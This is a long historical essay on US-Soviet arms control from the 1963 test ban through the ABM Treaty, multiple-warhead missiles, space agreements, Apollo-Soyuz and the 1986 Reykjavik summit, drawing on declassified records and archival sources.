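Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Kennedy and Khrushchev had met only once, at Vienna in 1961, and reached this agreement without a summit, through letters and trusted envoys. The treaty also forbids any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty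 (1963)*.

Leaving out underground tests satisfied Khrushchev, who wanted no inspectors, and also helped Kennedy at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted more tests and had argued in April that only testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. The Senate would almost certainly have rejected the treaty if they had testified against it. The Chiefs supported it after Kennedy accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

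The treaty largely held. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, although some underground explosions leaked. The American Baneberry test in December 1970 sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. American officials noticed Soviet "technical violations", but under a "gentlemen's agreement" neither government accused the other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

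The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was a clear success for public health. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons. About three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place underground, most of them after 1963.

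## Missile defence and multiple warheads, 1967 to 1972

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other with long-range missiles, and both were working on ways to shoot them down. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors at them, which in those years carried nuclear warheads. Soviet engineers began building the first working system, around Moscow, in 1962 or 1963 and planned to give it 128 interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002).

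In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep missile defences very small, but they failed in the same talks to limit a newer technology that allowed one missile to attack several targets. American leaders first had to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences were a problem, because a weapon that protects cities does not look dangerous. The test-ban talks had not required this step, since both governments already understood that fallout was harmful.

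### The case against defence

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, argued that each side was deterred from attacking as long as the other could absorb the blow and still hit back with overwhelming force. If one side built a defence, the other would worry about its own ability to hit back and add missiles until it was sure of getting through. Missiles cost less than the defences against them, so both countries would end up with more weapons and no more protection.

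Some American scientists had reached a similar view years earlier. In a passage that Emanuel Adler (1992) quotes in *The emergence of cooperation*, the engineer Jerome Wiesner recalled directing the staff of a 1950s government study that convinced him a major nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people however much the United States spent on defence. Wiesner later became President Kennedy's science adviser. By January 1967, McNamara and the heads of the armed forces had not been able to agree on ABMs, and President Lyndon Johnson called in current and former advisers to discuss the issue with them. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Wiesner among those advisers. Johnson held back from full deployment to find out whether Moscow would accept limits.

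British ministers put the idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London that February. The National Security Archive's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American diplomat's notes from the British record. Kosygin called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. He said the Americans would put any money they saved on defence into offensive weapons. But he also said he fully understood that defences were very costly and stimulated the other side to build new offensive weapons. He therefore knew the American reasoning, and had rejected its conclusion, months before he met Johnson.

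### Glassboro, June 1967

Kosygin came to the United States in June 1967 for a United Nations session on the Arab-Israeli war. On 23 and 25 June he met Johnson at Glassboro, a small college town in New Jersey. Benjamin Read collected their exchanges on missile defence in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, probably because a White House meeting the following February had discussed what Kosygin had actually agreed to.

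Kosygin had agreed to very little. On the first morning he told Johnson that the trouble came from offensive weapons, not from ABMs. At lunch McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin replied that he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race. McNamara said this was what he meant, but they got no further. Kosygin kept returning to a recent speech in which McNamara had compared the costs of attack and defence, and he complained of a "commercial approach".

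Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin offered to bring a delegation of experts from Moscow but saw no real prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Poor arrangements may have contributed to the failure. In a letter of 4 August, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported a talk with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. Thompson added that the lunch had ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that diplomats could not answer the military's technical arguments.

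The balance of forces probably mattered more than the seating. The United States still had many more long-range missiles, so a freeze in 1967 would have preserved its lead. Thompson assured Dobrynin that this was not the aim, but Soviet generals had good reason to notice that effect.

### Scientists in Moscow, December 1967

Soviet scientists were among the few civilians who could argue with the military on technical grounds. American scientists could already reach them through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. Participants spoke as individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments.

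A smaller group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967 under Pugwash auspices. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* is the American record of the meeting. Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, attended. The Soviet side included Aleksandr Shchukin, who later joined his country's delegation to the arms talks.

The Americans were in an awkward position because their own government had just decided to build an ABM system. The engineer Jack Ruina explained that it would have only a few radars and interceptors, which might stop a small Chinese attack but would be no use against a Soviet one. He added that American opponents of ABMs had found it hard to argue for restraint while the Soviet Union was building its own system.

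Paul Doty, who led the American group, said that each side made cautious assumptions about the other's plans and often overreacted, which escalated the arms race. George Rathjens, another American, said that the United States, for example, was developing missiles with several warheads in response to Soviet missile defences and might well be overreacting.

Wiesner explained that neither side could safely make deep cuts in its missiles unless both also limited their defences. He favoured cutting each side to a minimum deterrent, which he had once put at one or two hundred missiles. A defence becomes more important as the opposing force shrinks. A system that can stop 50 missiles makes little difference against 1,000, but it halves a force of 100.

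The Soviet scientists did not immediately change their minds. Shchukin doubted that ABMs had caused the multiple-warhead programme, and he again argued at length that improving defences was moral at any level of armament. Anatoly Blagonravov expected offensive missiles to improve whatever the other side did about defence, though he granted that defences could affect the number of missiles. The Soviet participants thought the Americans had changed their position, and were pleased that they were willing to discuss offence and defence together. Vladimir Khvostov called this new, and very different from what he had heard at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964.

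### A cancelled summit and the start of SALT

The Soviet Union agreed in the summer of 1968 to hold formal talks, and the two governments planned a summit. In August, on the eve of the announcement, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, as the Office of the Historian recounts. Johnson called off the announcement and left office in January 1969 without a second summit. Work on the Moscow defences slowed in 1968, and by 1969-70 the Soviet Union had completed only half of the planned interceptors.

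Richard Nixon, the new president, and Kissinger, now his national security adviser, initially supported missile defence. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified records to show how they ended up with a treaty that almost prohibited it. In the spring of 1969 they proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites, partly to protect American missile silos. They also saw it as a bargaining chip that might win Soviet concessions on offensive missiles. Safeguard nearly lost its funding that August, when the Senate split evenly and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

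The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, now expressed concern that ABM systems were destabilising, which was close to what McNamara had told Kosygin. Kissinger did not realise how far the Soviet position had shifted. He advised Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system against attacks by third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

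In April 1970 the American delegation offered an option under which each side could defend only its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected a refusal, which would have helped it get money for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that the news would leak, because Congress was unlikely to pay for a national system if Moscow would accept a minimal one.

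The talks then stalled over offensive weapons, partly because the Soviet Union wanted to count American nuclear forces based in Europe. Kissinger meanwhile dealt with Dobrynin through a "back channel" that bypassed the official negotiators. Early in 1970 he told Dobrynin that the United States might consider a limited agreement, while the American delegation was still pursuing a comprehensive one. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM agreement, together with some limits on offensive missiles.

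The back channel helped break the deadlock and ensured that Nixon got the credit, which Kissinger feared the delegation might take. But Burr stresses that the delegations worked out the ABM Treaty article by article, and that occasional secret messages could not have replaced this work.

### The limits agreed in Moscow, May 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty had no time limit. The Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers, was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent replacement. The summit also produced the space agreement that led to the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight.

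| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (maximum) | 44 | 62 |

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty allowed each country to protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with 100 interceptors at each site. It adopted a Soviet proposal to ban any defence of the whole national territory. It also banned sea-based, air-based and space-based systems and restricted radars, which take years to build, so their construction would have given early warning of a larger defence. Kissinger, however, admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the American proposal to defend missile silos.

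The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, but it did not cover bombers or limit the number of warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, which the agreements called "national technical means". Each also promised not to interfere with the other's. As in the 1963 test ban, negotiators avoided the old dispute over inspectors by limiting what each side could observe from outside.

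In 1974 the two countries cut the allowance to one ABM site each. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* records that the Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow and the United States its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed. The treaty survived the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret it for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space, and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002.

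### Did experts change the Soviet position?

Between 1967 and 1972 the Soviet government went from defending anti-ballistic missiles on moral grounds to proposing a ban on nationwide missile defences. Adler attributes this change to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

He starts from the fact that no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Leaders therefore had to rely on theories and models, which gave the people who made them unusual influence. American strategists and scientists developed the idea that two enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. The American government chose this idea as the basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union through talks and scientific contacts. In his account, the community began in one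 country and was never fully united, but its factions had enough in common to work together against rivals who believed that a nuclear war could be fought and won.

The rival explanation does not depend on persuasion. Missile defence was expensive, and Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro how many agencies were pressing him for money. The technology was also doubtful. In August 1970 CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had scaled back the Moscow system, probably because it recognised that an attacker could saturate or exhaust the defences. Finally, according to the Defense Department's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the Soviet build-up had replaced American superiority with rough parity by the time of SALT I, so a freeze would no longer leave Moscow far behind.

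The order of events does not show whether American theory persuaded the Soviets, because Soviet doubts about the Moscow system became visible at about the same time as the scientific meetings. Semenov's language at Helsinki does not settle the question either. A Soviet negotiator could have called ABMs destabilising because he accepted American theory or simply because he wanted to stop Safeguard.

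Other assessments of the scientists' role are cautious. *Arms Control Physics*, an article in Physics Today, credits Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers during the Cold War, but finds that the sources also show the limits of the conferences. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the discussions may have been necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, but not for the treaty itself, which ordinary bargaining might have produced anyway.

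Cost and technical doubt explain well why the Soviet Union stopped building missile defences, but less well why it wanted a treaty, since a government can abandon a poor system without promising never to build a better one. Fear of superior American technology was probably much of the reason. The experts contributed most clearly to the form of the bargain, by explaining why offence and defence belonged in the same negotiation and giving both governments a common vocabulary for it.

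### Why multiple warheads escaped

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) is one of several warheads on a single missile, each of which can strike a different target. American engineers developed MIRVs largely to overwhelm missile defences with more warheads than they could intercept. But Ruina had already warned the Moscow meeting that the other side might see them as weapons for a first strike. When the ABM Treaty limited defences to 200 interceptors, MIRVs largely lost their original purpose.

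The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in 1968 and was deploying its first ones in 1970, when the Soviet Union had not yet tested any. Each side proposed a ban that suited itself. The American version banned testing and deployment but not production, which would have prevented the Soviet Union from developing a reliable MIRV while letting the United States stockpile one it had already tested. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

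Washington also attached conditions that it expected Moscow to refuse. These included on-site inspections of anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars, according to the arms control specialist Michael Krepon in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Krepon quotes Dobrynin's memoir, in which Kissinger teases Dobrynin for cleverly proposing to ban "something you don't have and we already do".

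According to *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, the State Department favoured a ban on multiple warheads (MIRVs), but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. Krepon writes that the Pentagon was passionate about MIRVs but lukewarm about missile defence. Kissinger saw MIRVs as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying each year.

Verification was also difficult. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, but the photographs don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Wiesner had noted in Moscow that a missile with one warhead and a missile with several would count as equal units, although their military value was very different. He still thought launchers were the only practical thing to count, and the Interim Agreement counted them.

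### What MIRVs did to a first strike

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in 1,000 silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 can expect to destroy 800 silos. The victim would still have 200 missiles, while the attacker would have none.

If each missile carries three warheads, an attacker can aim two at each of the 1,000 silos with 2,000 warheads on 667 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attacker can expect to destroy 960 silos.

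| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos destroyed | 800 | 960 |
| Victim's remaining missiles | 200 | 40 |
| Attacker's remaining missiles | 0 | 333 |

Neither side has built any extra launchers, so both would still be within a limit like that of the Interim Agreement. But whoever fires first now ends up with about eight times as many missiles as the other side, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first. Smaller forces would not help, because the proportions are the same with 500 silos on each side.

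The calculation overstates how smoothly a real attack would go because it treats every shot as independent. A shared fault in guidance could make many warheads miss together, and the first explosions might destroy warheads arriving behind them. The victim might also launch its missiles before the attack arrived, or retaliate from submarines. Without making a successful first strike likely, MIRVs made land-based missiles more tempting targets and gave military planners a reason to demand more weapons.

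### Kissinger's regret and the question of timing

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973, sooner than the White House had expected. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more or heavier warheads. According to the Defense Department's history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack, and the new models fell within the SALT I limits.

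In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told a Senate committee that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon finds these remarks less than candid, because Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 about the threat that Soviet MIRVs would one day pose to American silos. Kissinger gave more weight to the immediate advantage of American MIRVs than to that threat.

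The outcome also exposed a weakness in McNamara's original argument. He had expected offensive forces to grow mainly in response to defences, so limiting defences should have slowed that growth. Writing in Arms Control Wonk (2016), Krepon observes that MIRVs kept the arms race going at full speed even after the ABM Treaty had banned national missile defences.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Neither side had an ABM system that could stop a large attack, and each feared what the other might build, so both could gain from limits. The United States was about to gain an advantage from MIRVs and had little reason to give it up. By the time it wanted to limit them, the Soviet Union had its own and did not want to give them up.

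Before 1968, a ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads would have been fairly easy to verify, because each country could observe the other's tests from outside its territory. Once a missile had flown successfully with several warheads, outside observers could not be sure how many it carried in its silo. In 1993 Washington and Moscow agreed to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect.

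## Space, from Sputnik to the Reykjavik summit

The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned missile defences in space before either the United States or the Soviet Union had any there. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed to develop them, and at Reykjavik in 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on deep nuclear cuts because they could not settle where the United States could test such defences. By then American and Soviet leaders had been writing to each other about space for almost thirty years. At first they saw it mainly as a place from which the other side might attack, and later also as an area for cooperation.

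### Sputnik and the American bases

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Both superpowers had announced plans to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a research programme involving scientists from 69 countries. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and Americans took the launch as a humiliation and a threat, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

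That December the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower about a possible summit. Eisenhower replied on 12 January in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958). He proposed that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes, and called this the most important problem in the world. Both countries were testing missiles that flew through space, and he wanted the tests to stop. He was willing to meet, but only after diplomats had worked on the issues, because he thought a badly prepared summit would raise hopes and then leave more distrust.

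The Soviet Union would have given up more under the proposal, because it covered long-range missiles, in which Moscow appeared to be ahead, but not the American bombers stationed around Soviet borders. Khrushchev said in a speech at Minsk that the Americans wanted "to prohibit that which they do not possess". In a second *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1958), Eisenhower replied that the United States had once offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons, and would take the same attitude to space.

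Bulganin had already written that a space agreement would meet no difficulties if the West banned nuclear weapons, stopped testing them and closed its military bases abroad, in a letter quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On 15 March the Soviet government formally proposed that states renounce the military use of space, launch rockets only under an agreed international programme and give up foreign bases, as a Soviet delegate explained in a United Nations debate (1958). Secretary of State John Foster Dulles welcomed this as the beginning of a response, but not "in a very acceptable form", according to The Press' *U.S. Rejects Soviet Offer On Bases* (1958).

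The two governments could not agree on a summit agenda either. Bulganin proposed about ten topics and Eisenhower eight, including German reunification. Bulganin would discuss the American topics only if every participant thought them necessary. Eisenhower wrote that under this rule the leaders would end up "glaring silently at each other across the table". They held no summit that year. According to a history of the negotiations published by FAS, Western governments kept proposing limits on the military use of space until 1962, but the Soviet Union refused to separate space from other disarmament issues.

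### Letters and scientists in 1962

US-Soviet cooperation in space began with messages of congratulation. When Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President John F. Kennedy sent Khrushchev a telegram expressing hope that the two countries could work together. The telegram appears in the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021). Ten months later John Glenn became the first American in orbit, and *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) suggested that the two countries pool their efforts.

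Kennedy's reply of 7 March, also in the National Security Archive's collection, proposed five projects. Each country would launch a weather satellite, with the two orbits at right angles, and share the pictures with everyone. Each would build a tracking station on its own soil with equipment supplied by the other. They would also map the Earth's magnetic field with one satellite each, test communications satellites and exchange findings in space medicine.

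In his reply of 20 March, Khrushchev accepted most of these proposals but did not take up the exchange of tracking stations. He also proposed an agreement on rescuing crews and spacecraft that came down by accident. He explained that cooperation could not go far before disarmament because "the principles for designing and producing military rockets and space rockets are the same." Space technology was dual-use, so explaining how a civilian launcher worked would also explain how a missile worked.

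Kennedy's officials tried to design the projects to avoid that problem. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the later joint flight, they wanted technical officials rather than leaders to negotiate. Each country would fly its own equipment and exchange only data. The negotiators were Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who later took part in the 1967 Moscow discussions on missile defence. Dryden first asked the State Department whether the president wanted real cooperation or propaganda, because he would negotiate differently for each. When Blagonravov brought up nuclear tests and spy satellites, Dryden replied that he had authority only over technical matters, and Blagonravov dropped the subjects.

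American and Soviet negotiators reached agreement in Geneva on 8 June 1962, after 12 days, on weather satellites, magnetic mapping and communications experiments. Kennedy halted further action during the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments announced the agreement only in December, as *The Partnership* recounts.

The results were poor. The Office of Technology Assessment found that Soviet weather data arrived late and was worse than expected, that the Soviet side received test signals but declined to send any, and that a joint study of space medicine did not appear until 1975. Dryden blamed secrecy. Kennedy made a much more ambitious proposal at the United Nations in September 1963, a joint expedition to the Moon, but after his death the Johnson administration went back to small steps.

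### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, a month after the Geneva agreement, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, showed that a nuclear explosion in space can damage distant satellites, including those of the country that set it off.

The air at that height is too thin for a nuclear explosion to produce a blast wave. Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* that the danger lasts because the Earth's magnetic field traps fast electrons from the bomb and its radioactive debris. The electrons bounce north and south along the field lines and drift eastward, forming a shell around the planet over several hours. A satellite whose orbit crosses the shell receives another dose of radiation on every pass.

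Electrons from Starfish Prime degraded solar panels, and two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, stopped transmitting within about five weeks. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion. Radiation damaged the transistors that decoded its commands, and it failed permanently in February 1963. At least eight satellites were damaged, including Britain's Ariel 1. The Kennedy administration postponed further high-altitude tests until the astronaut Walter Schirra had returned from orbit in October 1962. The Soviet Union carried out three large tests over Central Asia that autumn, the first on 22 October, the day Kennedy announced that there were missiles in Cuba.

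The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in space. Repeating an earlier test in space would now do far more damage because there are many more satellites. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a bomb of 110 kilotons or more at the same height would immediately endanger up to a fifth of the satellites in low orbit. The Earth would shield the rest from the direct effects of even a bigger bomb, but electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would threaten many more satellites for months and perhaps years.

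### A ban on weapons that nobody needed

The test ban did not stop a country from keeping an unexploded bomb in orbit, but American officials had already decided against doing so. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly in 1962 that the United States had no such programme and that starting one would be the surest way to provoke a Soviet one. A declassified paper from the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, quotes his statement. An internal policy paper published by the Office of the Historian recommended holding back as long as the Soviet Union did and seeking a tacit or negotiated ban.

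In September 1963 Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, offered an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Kennedy said the next day that he was willing to talk, according to the record of the United Nations debate. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on an American meeting of 8 October describes a minor obstacle. The Americans had written "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons", apparently because someone in the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department admitted that nobody clearly knew why. Secretary of State Dean Rusk insisted that the phrase had to include all nuclear weapons, and the military representative gave way.

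Kennedy preferred a UN General Assembly resolution to an executive agreement because it would avoid trouble with Congress. In Putnam's terms, he chose a form that needed hardly any consent at home. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), by acclamation on 17 October. It welcomed the two countries' stated intentions and called on all states to follow them, but such resolutions are not binding.

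The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, made the ban binding. It also declared that no country could claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. Article IV contains the arms control, and it treats orbit and the Moon differently:

| | In Earth orbit | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
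| Other weapons | Not banned | Banned |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not mentioned | Banned |

The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* points out that the Outer Space Treaty reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit and ground-based anti-satellite weapons all remained legal. Ordinary nuclear missiles, which pass through space without entering orbit, were legal too. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that entered orbit but came down before completing a full circuit, and the American government decided that this did not break the treaty. The treaty also gives no one the right to inspect a satellite before launch. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* describes one major American attempt to close part of this gap, the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late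 1970s, which produced no agreement.

The ban on orbiting bombs was easy to reach because an orbiting bomb is a bad weapon. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the Earth turns more than 22 degrees, so each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres west of the last. A bomb on board would come near a particular city only a few times a day, whereas a missile in a silo can be launched at any moment and arrive in half an hour. The bomb would also be hard to repair and easy to track. Both countries could give it up without losing anything they relied on, which was not true of multiple warheads a few years later.

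Some people did want weapons in space. *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter in a Cornell University Press book, describes how supporters of the ban had to overcome the US Air Force's ambition to control space as a new "high ground", when nobody knew what the Soviet programme might produce. The generals would probably have been much harder to overrule if they had already had a working system to defend.

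### Apollo-Soyuz, a deliverable in orbit

In 1969, the year Americans landed on the Moon, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, began writing to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their letters led to talks in 1970 on compatible equipment, according to *The Partnership*. The equipment was meant to let either country's spacecraft dock with the other's and rescue its crew. Moscow had rejected many earlier proposals, and its reasons for agreeing to this one are uncertain. Soviet spacecraft had twice failed to dock, in 1968 and 1969, so Moscow may have had a technical motive, but relations were also improving and a joint flight would make the Soviet Union look like America's equal.

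President Richard Nixon decided to use diplomatic and technical channels together, but a memorandum in the National Security Archive collection records that he held off writing to Kosygin until a concrete proposal seemed likely to succeed. By April 1972 officials had settled on a joint mission in 1975, according to The Space Review. Nixon and Kosygin signed the space agreement in Moscow on 24 May, two days before the ABM Treaty. The agreement was a deliverable in the strict sense, because engineers had already negotiated it and the leaders supplied the signatures and publicity.

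The engineers had to solve two main problems, docking and air pressure. Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other, so two craft of the same kind could not join. The new design put the same ring of guides and latches on both, and either could take the active part. The rings caught, lined the two craft up, and then drew them together until the joint was airtight. Apollo used pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, and Soyuz used ordinary air at normal pressure, so a cosmonaut who went straight across could have got the bends, as divers do when they surface too fast. The Americans built an airlock to go between the two craft, and the Soviet side lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the wait in the airlock.

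The two countries exchanged measurements, radio frequencies, flight procedures and enough safety information to trust each other's craft, but neither had to hand over the design of its rockets. About a hundred Americans and at most two hundred Soviet citizens on the project ever met in person. The craft docked on 17 July 1975, and the crews visited each other for two days while millions watched on television.

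Critics called the flight a "250 million dollar handshake" and complained that it gave away American technology. NASA put the cost at $214 million, not counting about $100 million of leftover Apollo hardware. Supporters answered that no important technology had changed hands and that the Soviet programme had become more open.

The political effect did not last. In 1977 the two countries renewed the agreement and studied a joint flight of the American shuttle and a Soviet space station, but Washington shelved the idea as relations worsened. In 1982 Reagan let the 1972 agreement lapse after the Polish government, a Soviet ally, imposed martial law, though some scientific exchanges continued. The Office of Technology Assessment reported at the time that the United States had severely cut back space cooperation. Its evidence is more specific than that of the National Security Archive, which writes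 that cooperation seemed untouched by the quarrels of the late 1970s and 1980s.

### Reagan's speech and the Geneva summit

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The idea was largely his own. On a visit to the American air-defence headquarters in 1979, he had been shocked to learn that the country could not stop even one incoming missile. The heads of the armed forces had recently advised him to give missile defence more attention, but most of the State and Defense departments learned of the announcement only days before the speech.

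The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied several layers of defence. The most attractive was an attack on missiles in the first few minutes of flight, while their engines were still burning. A missile is easy to see then, and it has not yet released its warheads, so one hit might destroy ten. But the missile is still over enemy territory, where only a weapon in space could reach it in time. Like orbiting bombs, most of these weapons would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment, so the United States would need a great many.

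Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said within days that the Americans wanted to be able to strike first without fear of retaliation. Even a leaky defence could alarm him, because a first strike would leave fewer Soviet warheads for it to stop. Suppose an American first strike left the Soviet Union with 40 missiles carrying three warheads each. A defence that could stop 100 warheads would barely matter against a full attack by thousands, but it would stop most of the remaining 120. Reagan said he had no such intention, and there is no sign that he did, but Soviet planners had to consider what the system could do.

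Nuclear talks had broken down by the end of 1983, after the United States began to deploy new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. In January 1985 Gromyko and Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to open new talks covering space weapons, long-range weapons and medium-range missiles together. Gorbachev came to power that March.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met at Geneva in November 1985. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arsenals, but they argued about SDI without getting closer to agreement. Reagan offered to open American laboratories to Soviet visitors and eventually to share the technology, but Gorbachev saw no reason to believe him.

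A legal dispute over the ABM Treaty sharpened the argument. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty's ban on developing or testing space-based defences covered only technologies that existed in 1972, so it would be free to test lasers and other new devices. It promised to follow the stricter reading for the time being, but Gorbachev could no longer count on the treaty alone to keep SDI out of space.

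### Two days at Reykjavik

In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting to prepare for a full summit in Washington. He and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October, with their foreign ministers, interpreters and note-takers. Both governments have declassified their records, which differ in wording but agree on the course of the talks.

The Americans had expected a preliminary discussion. Gorbachev instead read out a complete package of offers. He would halve long-range weapons, including the heavy missiles that most worried Washington, and remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French forces. In return, both sides would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and would confine work on space defences to laboratories. Experts led by Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general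 staff, worked through the night. By the last session the positions were close on nearly everything:

| Subject | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range weapons, first five years | Cut to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Same |
| Medium-range missiles | None in Europe, 100 warheads each elsewhere | Same |
| Second five years | Eliminate all ballistic missiles | Eliminate all long-range nuclear weapons |
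| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Testing defences in those ten years | Whatever the treaty permits | Only in laboratories |

The difference in the third row mattered because the United States was ahead in bombers and cruise missiles and would have kept them under its own version. The leaders came close to resolving it. Reagan said he would not mind eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and according to the American record Shultz added, "Let's do it."

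Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on the last item, missile defence. Gorbachev asked why Reagan would need a defence if the missiles were gone. Reagan compared it to keeping gas masks after countries had banned poison gas, in case somebody cheated or a madman acquired a missile. He asked why a defence should trouble a country that no longer had missiles for it to stop, and repeated his offer to share the system. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for dairies.

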